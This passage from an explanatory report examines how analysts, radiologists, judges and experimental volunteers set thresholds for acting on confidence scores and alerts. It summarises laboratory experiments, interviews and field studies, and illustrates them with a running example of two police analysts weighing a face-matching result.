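| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

Students reacted far too little to the costs. Swapping the costs should have moved their setting by about 1.75, but across all three groups it moved by less than 0.5. They responded better to the share of faulty products, moving the setting by about 1.9 when the best setting moved by about 3.5. Much of that response came from the group that saw how trustworthy each colour was, whose members moved the setting about as far as they should have. This group also lost the fewest points, 8.7 per product compared with 11.8 for the group without extra figures, although it hardly reacted to the costs.

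A second experiment, with 57 students, confirmed this. The researchers started from a batch with 30% faulty products and costly false alarms. They then changed either the share of faulty products or the costs, by amounts that lowered the best setting by 2.6 in both cases, from 1.7 to −0.9. Students who saw how trustworthy each colour was lowered their setting by 2.9 when the share changed, slightly too much, but by only 0.9 when the costs changed. Students who saw how many faulty and intact products the system classified correctly lowered theirs by about 0.9 in both cases, roughly a third of the right amount.

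When Botzer and colleagues asked the students how they had chosen their settings, many said they had looked for a point where they could be about 95% sure of one colour and about 85% sure of the other. The average settings fit that account well. It explains why costs made so little difference, because a student who insists on 95% certainty has set her standard without considering the cost of an error. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a conventional level of confidence, so other people may favour a different figure. But an analyst who wants to be "95% sure" before acting on anything would also be making the mistake of ignoring the cost of errors.

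Individual settings also varied widely around the averages. In the batches with 15% faulty products, the average setting was 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The differences in costs and in the figures on screen explain only part of that spread, since students on the same course, doing the same task for the same rewards, set very different thresholds.

### Whether practice helped

These students improved little with practice. Over the four settings in each batch, they adjusted slightly better to the share of faulty products, but not to the costs. They also spent less time on each decision, down from about 17 seconds to 10 in the first experiment, which suggests that they settled on a method early and stuck to it. Forty products is not much practice, so the experiment cannot rule out that people learn over months. But they would need to keep track of the results, and the differences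 can be small, as the table of Ruth's errors shows.

After setting the threshold, the students followed the signal more than 90% of the time, but they were more likely to overrule a red signal when faults were rare and a green one when faults were common. Since they knew nothing about a product except its colour, and the colours were informative enough to follow in every batch, overruling them could only lose points on average. A student who had already raised the threshold because faults were rare allowed for that rarity again when she ignored a red signal, much as Ruth might count the customs note twice.

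An earlier experiment had a more favourable result. According to Botzer and colleagues, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen found in 1998 that people who adjusted a warning system's threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, but still did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. The two findings are compatible if misplacing the threshold did little harm in that task, as is the case near the best criterion in Ruth's table. So a difference between two analysts' thresholds doesn't by itself show that either is doing much harm. The harm depends on how far each threshold is from the best one and on how serious an error is.

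### Why people choose badly

In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analyze theoretically when users can set a threshold well. They identify two obstacles. People find it hard to work out the right setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and they struggle to collect the information they would need.

Both obstacles are probably worse for an analyst than for Botzer's students, who learned the truth about every product within seconds. If Ruth follows up a wrong match, she finds out, but Karim may never hear that a match he set aside was right. Analysts therefore learn about their false alarms but very little about their misses, which would tend to push their thresholds up.

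Even the feedback they do get accumulates slowly. Suppose Ruth follows up twenty matches with scores of about 0.72 and fourteen prove correct. Her success rate is 70%, but with so small a sample, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%. If the unit's threshold for the action is 0.75, she can't tell from her own record whether matches like these are above or below it. She and Karim would have to pool their results for some time to find out.

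People may also fail to notice which setting suits them. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) asked 47 people to correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker. It highlighted suspect words without suggesting corrections, and participants knew it sometimes highlighted correct words and missed misspelled ones. The researchers varied the highlighting threshold and the difficulty of the text, and measured each person's spelling ability.

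The best threshold depended on both the participant's spelling ability and the passage's difficulty. Good spellers working on easier passages made 30% fewer errors when the tool highlighted words more readily. But participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold at which they had done better. With only 47 participants, the experiment could have missed a weak preference for the better setting. Even so, an analyst's preference for a high or low alert setting is poor evidence that the setting helps her.

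Gadala and colleagues also explain why intuition is a poor guide to who needs which setting. In their example of a car's collision alarm, novice drivers overlook more hazards, which suggests that they need a more sensitive alarm. But novices may also brake dangerously at false alarms that experts ignore, which suggests a less sensitive one. Only a test with drivers can show which effect is larger. The same argument applies to giving a newcomer to the police unit a lower alert threshold than an experienced colleague. The extra alerts might help her find matches she would have overlooked, or might lead her to pursue the wrong ones.

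Letting people choose can still have benefits. Botzer and colleagues describe a study of forecasting software in which users were more satisfied when they could change the display and pick the forecasting model. Their forecasts were no better overall, because some picked poor models, but those who picked accurate models did better than people who were assigned the same models. Botzer and colleagues nevertheless recommend calculating thresholds and setting them automatically wherever possible.

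### When the forecaster is unsure

A score can come with a warning about its own reliability. For example, the police program might return 0.72 for the terminal match and add that the image is poor. An experiment in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) shows that such a warning can make people either more or less cautious. Earlier research on forecasts had found more risk-averse decisions, which is also the common expectation.

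In one experiment, 296 American adults recruited online played electricity grid operators in an area prone to wildfires. Each participant saw 36 charts forecasting the wind speed over the next hour, and for each one decided whether to leave a circuit on or shut it off. Shutting it off was the protective action, because winds above 50 miles an hour might bring a tree down on a live line. The risk that the wind would exceed that speed varied from 0% to 95%. Some charts had a caption saying that expert forecasters had high confidence in the forecast, some had a caption saying they had low confidence, and some had no caption.

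Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for each correct decision. They paid 2 cents whenever they shut off the circuit, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind passed the limit. An unnecessary shut-off therefore left them 7 cents worse off than leaving the circuit on, and failing to shut it off when necessary left them 13 cents worse off than shutting it off. Under the C/(C + M) rule, the best cut-off was a risk of 7/20, or 35%, so participants should have left the circuit on at a risk of 25% and shut it off at 50% or 75%.

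Low expert confidence moved people away from that policy on both sides of the threshold. The table shows how it changed the odds of a shut-off, compared with the same forecasts without a caption. The last column shows what this means for someone who would otherwise have shut off the circuit half the time.

| Forecast risk | Effect of low confidence on the odds of a shut-off | Shut-offs, if 50% without the caption |
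|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% higher | 65% |
| 50% | 26% lower | 43% |
| 75% | 42% lower | 37% |

The effect at 50% is the least certain of the three because its range of plausible values comes close to zero. High confidence made little difference except at a risk of 95%, where it made people more likely to shut off the circuit. The pattern was broadly the same in two further experiments, with 314 and 312 participants, in which the researchers showed the experts' confidence through symbols, colour or shading as well as text.

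The caption made decisions depend less on the forecast, which a simple change of threshold can't explain. If the caption had made people more cautious about fire, shut-offs would have risen at every level of risk, and if it had made people more reluctant to cut the power, shut-offs would have fallen at every level. Fygenson and colleagues conclude that low confidence made participants less certain which action the forecast called for.

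That may be quite reasonable. Someone who distrusts a forecast should treat a 25% risk as possibly higher and a 75% risk as possibly lower, which brings both closer to the threshold and makes the decision harder. In this experiment, participants who heeded the caption tended to lose money because the researchers had matched the outcomes to the percentages in the forecasts, which participants had no way of knowing. Outside the laboratory, experts who doubt a forecast often have good reason to.

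If analysts respond the same way, a note about poor image quality would lead Ruth to follow up more of the weak matches and fewer of the strong ones. A unit that counted only her total follow-ups might see no change. To detect the shift, it would have to compare her decisions at several score levels, as Fygenson and colleagues did at several levels of risk.

The experiment is better evidence of the direction of such effects than of the level at which a professional would act. Each chart was a separate problem that participants had to decide on at once, whereas Ruth can wait for phone records, although the terminal match may matter less by the time they arrive. Participants also risked only a few cents and had no experience of running a grid. Fygenson and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar task, in which different ways of displaying uncertainty had similar effects on experienced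 grid operators and members of the public, but the operators tolerated much less risk overall.

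## Interviews and field studies of analysts

Working analysts know their subject, can usually look for more evidence, and may have to defend a decision years later, whereas laboratory volunteers judge isolated items and seldom have to explain themselves. Researchers could study how analysts use confidence scores by showing them results with different scores and asking which ones they would act on. A brief search found no published study that does this, though one may exist. Researchers have instead studied how far officials trust a model, how analysts reason through a case, and whether analysts can tell real alerts from harmless ones. These studies don't measure the score an analyst needs before acting, but they help explain why that score might differ between analysts.

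*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, is about analysts who use machine learning. They wrote it for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security and new technology, after consulting people in the field. According to the news site UKAuthority, they concluded that much depends on the analyst's expertise, and that how analysts handle a model's output is highly specific to the context. They recommended letting analysts help test new tools and tailoring explanations of a model to the reader, since analysts and data scientists need different ones. These conclusions fit the idea that confidence thresholds vary with the person and the task, but UKAuthority's account gives no thresholds or number of participants, so it can't show how much thresholds vary.

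### Enough to investigate, but not to act

CETaS later studied the officials who receive such intelligence. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other government staff. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials worked through a fictional scenario about election security. Some of the intelligence supposedly came from a machine-learning classifier, but the researchers had invented its results.

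The officials thought the classifier's findings were useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but not enough on their own for high-stakes action. Ruth and Karim's unit likewise judged the terminal match worth following up but not certain enough for a report. The exercise is the closest thing to direct evidence that practising officials set different thresholds for different actions. However, it measured their stated confidence, not the score at which each would act, so it can't show whether the officials, like most laboratory volunteers, adjusted their thresholds less than the stakes required.

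They also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. An analyst might similarly accept that the dealer was in the terminal, but not that he was there to arrange an export. If she left the export plan out of her report, a colleague could easily conclude that she had rejected the match.

All the officials were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could check. They may have been combining evidence, since an independent source that supports a match justifies acting on a lower score. Or they may have distrusted the classifier so much that they would have wanted a second source whatever its score. Only in the first case might a score of 0.99 have been enough by itself for some decisions. The exercise didn't distinguish between these explanations, although the officials examined AI findings much more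 closely than they usually examine other intelligence.

Holding AI to a stricter standard can be reasonable if nobody knows how often the system is right. It is harder to justify if a human source with the same record would pass, because an error does the same harm whatever its source. The exercise couldn't test for such a double standard because it had no matched human source, but an experiment with members of the public had one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports how often people changed their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People switched more often for the human when the description of the adviser inspired high confidence, for instance by mentioning "extensive testing and training", and more often for the algorithm when the description inspired low confidence. So they didn't simply hold the algorithm to a stricter standard, although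 security officials may well behave differently.

Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could take up all the time the system saves. In the earlier formulas, the officials' preference for corroboration every time means checking first over a very wide range of probabilities. That makes sense for national security decisions if a check is quick and reliable, but much less sense for a lead that takes an hour to follow.

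The sixteen officials also didn't judge independently, because those with technical expertise led the discussion and others were left out of parts of it. One official admitted to knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Someone who doesn't know what a score means hasn't really set a threshold, though an observer might record this official's as very high. Hughes and colleagues also caution that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching.

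The study doesn't cover the kind of decision Ruth and Karim face. It excluded operational and tactical decisions, as well as the use of AI findings to justify investigations or apply for warrants, and suggested all of these for future research.

### From a score to a word

Senior officials may never see a model's score. Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a finished report usually needs to say only that someone used AI in preparing it. The analyst remains responsible for examining the model's error rates and allowing for them in the conclusions. One participant said that if a report demands any skill or interpretation from the reader, "it has gone wrong". A senior official who relies on the report therefore also relies on a threshold that the analyst chose and may not have written down.

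British intelligence analysts attach two statements about uncertainty to their conclusions. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025), a government guide, describes a Probability Yardstick, which is a standard set of words for how likely something is, and separate Analytical Confidence Ratings for a related aspect of uncertainty. In the terminal match, Ruth might think it likely that the man is the dealer but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on one blurred image. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.72 whether she is hesitating because she doubts the match is likely or because she has little confidence in her judgment.

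Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts summarize a model's performance in a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the wording of a report. An analyst would first reduce several technical measures, such as the share of flagged items that are true, to two measures of how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been in the past. She would then combine these two into the single rating.

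Two analysts could disagree at every step, such as whether accuracy on test images applies to a port camera, how much a patchy record should count, or which word fits the result. Someone who compared only their final wording couldn't tell which step had caused the difference. The rating also describes the model's general performance, so it's the same for a match scored at 0.72 as for one scored at 0.95. The analyst would still need the score of the individual match, along with whatever else she knows about the case. The proposal came out of interviews and workshops, and the researchers didn't test whether it makes analysts more consistent.

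### How experienced analysts use context

The officials in the exercise asked for context, and supplying it is much of an analyst's job. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong described interviews with six experienced analysts in British defence intelligence in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021). Each analyst recounted a memorable task from beginning to end in a video call of about 30 to 45 minutes. One researcher grouped their statements into themes, and each analyst checked a diagram of their own reasoning.

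The analysts said they start with a rough account of the situation and use intuition to fill the gaps. One described intuition as a combination of experience and accumulated knowledge, from which an analyst knows what to expect of a group and what hasn't happened before. The same analyst compared the work to that of a family doctor, who sees many things that are normal and has to spot the one that needs investigating. If Ruth knows that dealers often visit the terminal on Tuesdays, a match there on a Tuesday is weak evidence of a conspiracy, even if she is sure the match is correct.

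The analysts also knew from experience where to look. One said that people find out how much more information exists only by "knowing which databases to interrogate". This knowledge can affect an analyst's threshold because it makes items quicker to check. Suppose either kind of error is as bad as losing 10 hours of work, and a reliable check takes an experienced analyst one hour but a newcomer three. The experienced analyst should check a match first if the probability that it is true is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the newcomer should do so only from 0.3 to 0.7. If both put the probability at 0.72, the newcomer should act at once and the experienced analyst should check. The experienced analyst would look more cautious, although both weigh the errors in the same way.

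Several analysts looked for evidence against their own account. One built a worst case and a best case to compare with the most plausible scenario, and another described appointing a colleague as devil's advocate. But an analyst who was stuck might also set aside information that seemed to come "from a different jigsaw". This can help the inquiry if the information is false, but if it is true, the analyst can end up keeping a mistaken account.

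Suppose Karim believes that the clerk worked alone and drops the terminal match because it doesn't fit. If he has independent evidence for his belief, such as messages in which the clerk deals directly with the buyers, he is right to consider the match less likely to be correct. If the belief is only his first guess, he is setting a higher threshold for items that contradict him. That habit would do the most harm with items like this match, which is highly critical to the storyline. The interviews show that analysts both challenge and prune their accounts, but they don't establish how often analysts remove something true.

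The analysts also needed to know when to stop researching. One said that nobody can research everything and that the sense of having done enough "comes over time". This is a kind of threshold for the amount of research, not for a model's score. Two analysts could agree that a match has a 72% chance of being true and still disagree about whether they have done enough research to report it.

All of this evidence comes from experienced people's memories of their reasoning, and they may remember unusual successes better than routine work. Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed no novices, so they can't show which of these habits come from experience. They also didn't check whether the analysts' conclusions were correct. Their advice to designers still follows fairly directly from the interviews. They argue that analysts can't properly apply their expertise to a result when the system doesn't supply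 the reasoning behind it. Ruth, for example, couldn't tell whether the program had already counted her customs note.

### Right answers without good explanations

Analysts may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was, so it helps to watch them decide. A good place to do this is a security operations centre, where staff monitor a company's computer networks and sort through automatic alerts, many of which have harmless causes. Each alert calls for a decision much like Ruth and Karim's, because investigating a harmless alert wastes time, but ignoring a genuine one can let an attacker in.

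Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, first looked for earlier studies in which analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) had to explain their decisions. Among 257 documents they found 55 studies of users, only 14 of which were explicitly limited to SOC staff. They judged that only one, a study of four participants by Kersten and colleagues, had really addressed the question. They weren't looking for research on thresholds, but their search gives an idea of how rarely researchers have tested working analysts.

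The researchers then tested 12 full-time analysts at one centre in German-speaking Europe. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six cases, which the researchers had taken from real alerts at the same centre some weeks earlier. The analysts used their normal tools and data but could not consult each other or use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alert was genuine and wrote down why.

| Cause of the alert | Status | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations, out of 12 |
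|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan by the company's own server | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule permits | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Attempt to contact a server that controls malware | Genuine | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Unstable Wi-Fi connection | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | Genuine | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. Moosmann and colleagues count valid explanations for only 22 of those 60, although their results for the individual cases add up to 23. The gap between correct decisions and valid explanations was largest for the developers' traffic, which eleven analysts recognised as harmless but only one could explain. Some confirmed afterwards that it had felt normal.

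The researchers attribute the gap to intuition, experience or rules of thumb, but allow that some analysts may have had good reasons that they failed to express. Some explanations may also have been rushed, since the analysts had about five minutes per case and eleven of the twelve used the full half hour. Knowing that most alerts are harmless would also have helped the analysts. Answering "harmless" every time would have been right on four of the six cases, or 67%, so a score of 83% shows less skill than it seems to.

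The standard for a valid explanation was fairly strict. Three reviewers judged whether each answer showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst, and they initially agreed on 82% of their ratings. They rejected answers that only repeated the alert's label, such as "Suspected Botnet". Rejecting these answers seems right for the question of thresholds too, because an analyst who repeats the label has added no evidence and so has no more reason to act than the alert alone provides.

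### Why these errors don't reveal a threshold

Of the twelve decisions that weren't correct, three were blanks. By the study's labels, the other nine were four misses and five false alarms. One analyst treated both the connectivity check and the Wi-Fi fault as genuine and missed neither of the real threats. Two others missed the malware contact but raised no false alarms. Different thresholds could explain this pattern, but so could different knowledge of Wi-Fi and malware, and two genuine alerts per person are too few to tell which. Separating threshold from skill would take many more alerts per analyst, preferably with a score on each.

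One of the labels may also be wrong. Moosmann and colleagues classify the connectivity check as harmless, but in a footnote they call it "a true alarm" because the machine that ran the check should never have done so. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts marked correct on that case were wrong and the three marked wrong were correct, which would cut overall accuracy from 83% to 75%. A unit that measures its analysts' error rates could have the same problem if it isn't sure which matches were true.

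When a company's own scanner triggers an alert for scanning, the system has correctly detected a scan, but no attack has taken place. Moosmann and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such an alert counts as false. Two analysts could therefore agree about what the scanner did and still label the alert differently. A score of 0.9 might also be well calibrated as the chance of a scan but far too high as the chance of an attack.

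Many of the analysts complained that they lacked information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the company's equipment database. They had trouble finding it in the time available. So Ruth and Karim may have different evidence even if they have access to the same files. Unless both can say what they found and relied on, the unit can't tell whether their thresholds differ or only their evidence does. Given these findings, that could happen often, even between analysts who are usually right.

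### Years of service, subject knowledge and time with the tool

People often attribute such differences to experience, which can mean years in the job, knowledge of the subject, or familiarity with a particular tool. An analyst can have one of these without the others. A detective with twenty years' service may never have used a face-matching program, while a recruit who has spent six months checking its results may know its weaknesses well but have little idea how car thieves work.

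Years of service seemed to have little bearing on performance in the security centre, though the group was small. One analyst with more than ten years in computing gave some of the weakest explanations, while another who rated their own ability as low gave several good ones. Moosmann and colleagues say that the three strongest participants had different backgrounds (computer support, networks and software development) and attribute their success to their method. These three compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the equipment database and looked for related events. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and didn't look at the details of the alerts.

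Good method probably helps, but the individual results don't fit this account neatly. Four analysts judged all six alerts correctly, but none of them gave more than two valid explanations. The analyst with the most valid explanations, four, got one alert wrong. The researchers also singled out two analysts as strong even though both explained fewer cases than a colleague they left out. Twelve people and six cases are too few to settle which kind of background matters. The study measured accuracy and explanations, so it would not show whether a long-serving analyst had an unusually high or low threshold.

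Subject knowledge has a clearer role because it gives analysts evidence beyond the score. Hughes and colleagues argue that an analyst needs more subject knowledge than the model has to judge whether its output is relevant. The same knowledge can make analysts dismiss a model's output when it conflicts with their own views. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) includes interviews with fraud analysts who had reviewed card transactions with the help of a model's explanations. One analyst considered the explanations more carefully only if they consistently fitted with existing knowledge and experience. Another said it was quicker to stop using the explanations if one made no sense. Ignoring them saves time when the model is wrong, but it also means missing warnings that could have corrected the analyst's own mistakes.

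A third fraud analyst read and double-checked the explanations, but expected to work faster as trust in them grew. Experience with the tool should change how an analyst uses a score, because someone who has followed up many matches learns how often a score of 0.72 is right on the unit's own images. Hughes and colleagues' interviewees similarly thought that trying out new technology and having a record of its past results would help analysts judge it. However, the fraud interviews were informal and covered what analysts thought they did or would do, without measuring their thresholds.

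Frequent use isn't enough by itself, since one analyst in the security centre struggled with an interface like the one the centre used every day. Analysts can also learn a tool easily without learning when to doubt it. *SmartBook* (2023) describes a trial of an AI system that drafts situation reports, with ten intelligence analysts and two decision-makers from Canadian government boards. Seventy per cent of participants strongly agreed that most analysts would learn to use it very quickly, and 80% strongly disagreed that it was difficult to navigate and use. Those answers concern usability and don't show whether participants would trust the system too much.

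*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* treats general experience with AI, familiarity with it and knowledge of it as related but distinct. Its statistical estimates suggest that people become more willing to switch to the advice they are given as their experience of AI grows, up to a point, and then less willing. If analysts are similar, a comparison of novices and experts could show no difference even though people in between relied on the advice most. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more familiar. That would be sensible if the officials had seen a system perform well, but using AI at home doesn't show them whether a face-matching program works on blurred images from a port.

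The difference between these kinds of experience can determine what the unit does with a match. Suppose Ruth has spent fifteen years on car crime but is new to the program, while Karim is a recent recruit who has followed up sixty port matches with scores of about 0.72, of which nine proved correct. Ruth takes the score at face value and adds her customs note, which doubles the odds, so she puts the probability at 0.84. Karim doesn't know about the note, and estimates 0.15 from his record. If they combine his record with her note, they get about 0.26. That is well below the 0.75 they need to enter the match in the case file, but high enough to justify asking for the passenger list.

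## Records of professionals judging similar cases

Suppose Ruth acts on about 39% of the matches she receives and Karim on about 30%. The unit could conclude nothing from that difference if Ruth received clearer photographs. Researchers who compare doctors or judges avoid this problem by studying workplaces that assign cases almost at random, for instance by giving each new case to whoever is on duty. Over thousands of cases, everyone gets much the same mix, so a lasting difference in how often two people say yes comes from the people, not the cases. Economists call this a judges design, after early studies that compared judges.

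Cases are rarely assigned to professionals strictly at random. Patients differ between night and day shifts, and between city and rural hospitals. Researchers therefore compare professionals who work at the same place and at similar times, then check whether any other known feature of the cases predicts who received them.

A simpler method is to give everyone the same cases. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians each read the same 128 chest scans. Each recognised between 62% and 94% of the pneumonia cases, and correctly cleared between 30% and 89% of the other patients. Records of ordinary work avoid two problems with this method. People may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and few researchers can persuade thousands of professionals to take a test.

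### Two explanations for the same rate

You can't infer someone's threshold from how often they act, even if the rota is fair. Suppose Ruth and Karim each receive 1,000 matches, of which 200 are true, and judge them by eye. Karim, who is good at faces, thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so he acts on any match with more than a 20% chance of being true. The table uses the bell curves of signal detection theory, with peaks two standard deviations apart for someone good at faces and one apart for someone poor at them.

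| Analyst | Matches acted on | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim: good at faces, threshold 0.20 | 295 | 127 | 32 |
| Ruth, if she is as good as Karim but has a threshold of 0.11 | 385 | 203 | 18 |
| Ruth, if she has Karim's threshold but is poor at faces | 385 | 247 | 62 |

Ruth would act on 385 matches in either of two cases. If she is as good as Karim at judging faces, she needs less confidence than he does before acting. If she is poor at it, she applies the same standard as he does, but her impressions are too vague for her to rate many of the false matches below a 20% chance. A supervisor who saw only the total might tell her to be more careful, which would be the wrong advice if her problem is skill.

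Ruth's misses help show whether she differs from Karim in skill or in threshold. An analyst with Karim's skill who acts on more matches than he does should have no more misses than he has. So if Ruth acts on more matches and also has more misses, she must be less skilled. If she acts on more and has fewer misses, she may have his skill and a lower threshold, but that isn't certain. She would have to be more skilled only if the difference in misses were larger than the number of extra matches she acted on.

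### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to 4.7 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Between 1999 and 2015, 3,199 radiologists read the X-rays, and each X-ray usually went to whoever was on call. The study involves no confidence scores. The radiologist writes a report on the image, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray decides on treatment in consultation with her.

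The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one within the next ten days. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists, a patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis ranged from 8.9% to 12.3%, and the chance of a miss ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%.

The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it. Every 100 extra diagnoses went with about 29 extra misses. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, every 100 extra diagnoses would have gone with between 0 and 100 fewer misses. Assuming equal skill would therefore imply that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes patients more likely to come back with it untreated.

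This result would mean little if the radiologists who made the most diagnoses had also received the sickest patients. Chan and colleagues found a small imbalance of that kind across all 104 local hospital groups. But in the 44 groups where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists, the imbalance nearly vanished and the relationship was slightly stronger. The relationship also remained under all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics they tried as controls. A miss enters the records only if the patient returns to a veterans' hospital, so they repeated the analysis with patients who relied heavily on those hospitals, and the main findings held.

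### Separating skill from threshold

Measuring each radiologist's skill and threshold also requires knowing how many false alarms she raised. The records don't contain that number, because doctors often can't tell whether a patient had pneumonia once the patient has taken antibiotics. Random assignment lets researchers estimate it, because about the same share of each radiologist's patients should have the disease. Chan and colleagues estimate that share at 5.1% of patients who might plausibly have had it, or 51 in 1,000. If a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 100 of 1,000 such patients and misses 10 cases, she has found 41 true cases and raised 59 false alarms.

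Many combinations of skill and threshold could still produce the same pair of error rates. To choose among them, the researchers assumed that radiologists' impressions follow bell curves, much as in the laboratory model. Skill, measured as the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition, averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th.

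They also estimated how much worse each radiologist considered a miss than a false alarm. The average was 6.7 times as bad, with a range of 5.6 to 7.9. Under the C/(C + M) rule, an average radiologist should diagnose pneumonia at any probability above 0.13, and most others would have thresholds between about 0.11 and 0.15. So radiologists differed fairly little in the probability they needed before acting, although their diagnosis rates differed a good deal.

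When a simulation gave all the radiologists average skill but didn't change how they weighed the two errors, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Making them all weigh the errors the same way, without changing their skill, cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because each radiologist's threshold for diagnosis depends on both skill and how they weigh the errors.

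These percentages depend on the bell curves, but the finding that skill differs does not. The two labels are also broader than they sound. Skill includes effort and how clearly the radiologist explains her findings to the doctor. A radiologist who overestimates her own skill at reading scans may diagnose too few patients, and the model would count this as less worry about misses.

### Why weaker readers diagnosed more

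Less skilled radiologists tended to set a lower cut-off on their own impressions. This makes sense when misses are much worse than false alarms, because a radiologist who knows she often overlooks pneumonia does better to treat doubtful cases too. It stops making sense at very low levels of skill. A radiologist who could see nothing useful in an X-ray would put every patient at the average risk of about 5%, which is below the threshold of 0.13, so she would diagnose nobody. As skill improves from there, the best cut-off first falls and then rises, and most of the radiologists were in the range where it rises.

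A uniform rule can therefore do harm. Suppose the unit orders Ruth, who is poor at comparing faces, to act on no more matches than Karim does. She then acts on only 295, with 177 false alarms and 82 misses. If each miss counts as four false alarms, her weighted error total rises from 495 to 505. Training her to compare faces as well as Karim does would instead reduce it to 255.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, imposing the best single cut-off on all radiologists reduced false alarms but added enough misses to leave patients worse off overall. Adjusting the cut-off to each radiologist's skill helped slightly, and raising the skill of the weakest radiologists helped much more. Combining two radiologists' impressions of each X-ray achieved 35% of the improvement that perfect diagnosis would bring, but the researchers call this an upper bound because two radiologists at one hospital may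 make the same mistakes.

Nobody actually trained or paired the radiologists, and the comparison leaves out the cost of training. It also assumes that the hospitals weigh missed cases against false diagnoses roughly as their radiologists do. If the hospitals cared far less about misses than the radiologists do, the radiologists would be diagnosing far too many patients for the hospitals, and a rule that made them diagnose fewer could help more than training.

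### Years of service and practice at the task

Older and more experienced radiologists were more skilled on average, as were those whose work included a larger share of chest X-rays. The more skilled radiologists spent longer on each report but wrote shorter ones. The rank of their medical school hardly mattered. Skilled radiologists also gave slightly less weight to missed diagnoses. Greater skill and less weight on misses would both lead a veteran to diagnose fewer patients than a beginner, so she could look more cautious about acting mainly because she reads X-rays more accurately.

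Experience is a poor predictor of how an individual radiologist will judge, because radiologists with the same background differed widely. Among the ten clinicians who read the same scans, the juniors were slightly more accurate than the consultants, though the difference could easily be chance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* reports that, among 140 radiologists, none of years of service, specialism in chest imaging or experience with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI assistance improved a radiologist's performance.

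### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges in many American courts see a risk score, unlike the veterans' radiologists. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicts the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, then recommends release or detention. Judges can override the recommendation. Cases are assigned to judges almost at random.

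The researchers removed differences in threshold by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would do exactly as well, whatever share the judge released. Any gap therefore reflects how well the judge tells risky defendants from safe ones.

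Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases are assigned to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges see comparable defendants, and lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain. The researchers used the lenient judges' results to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, and several methods gave similar estimates.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

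The best judges were about as lenient as the rest. They overrode the algorithm about as often as weak judges did for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides. Experience would not identify them either, because strong and weak judges had served for similar numbers of years. The one notable difference in background was that strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

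The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weak judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This made them stricter but no more accurate. Similarly, an analyst might set aside good matches for a month after a false match embarrassed the unit.

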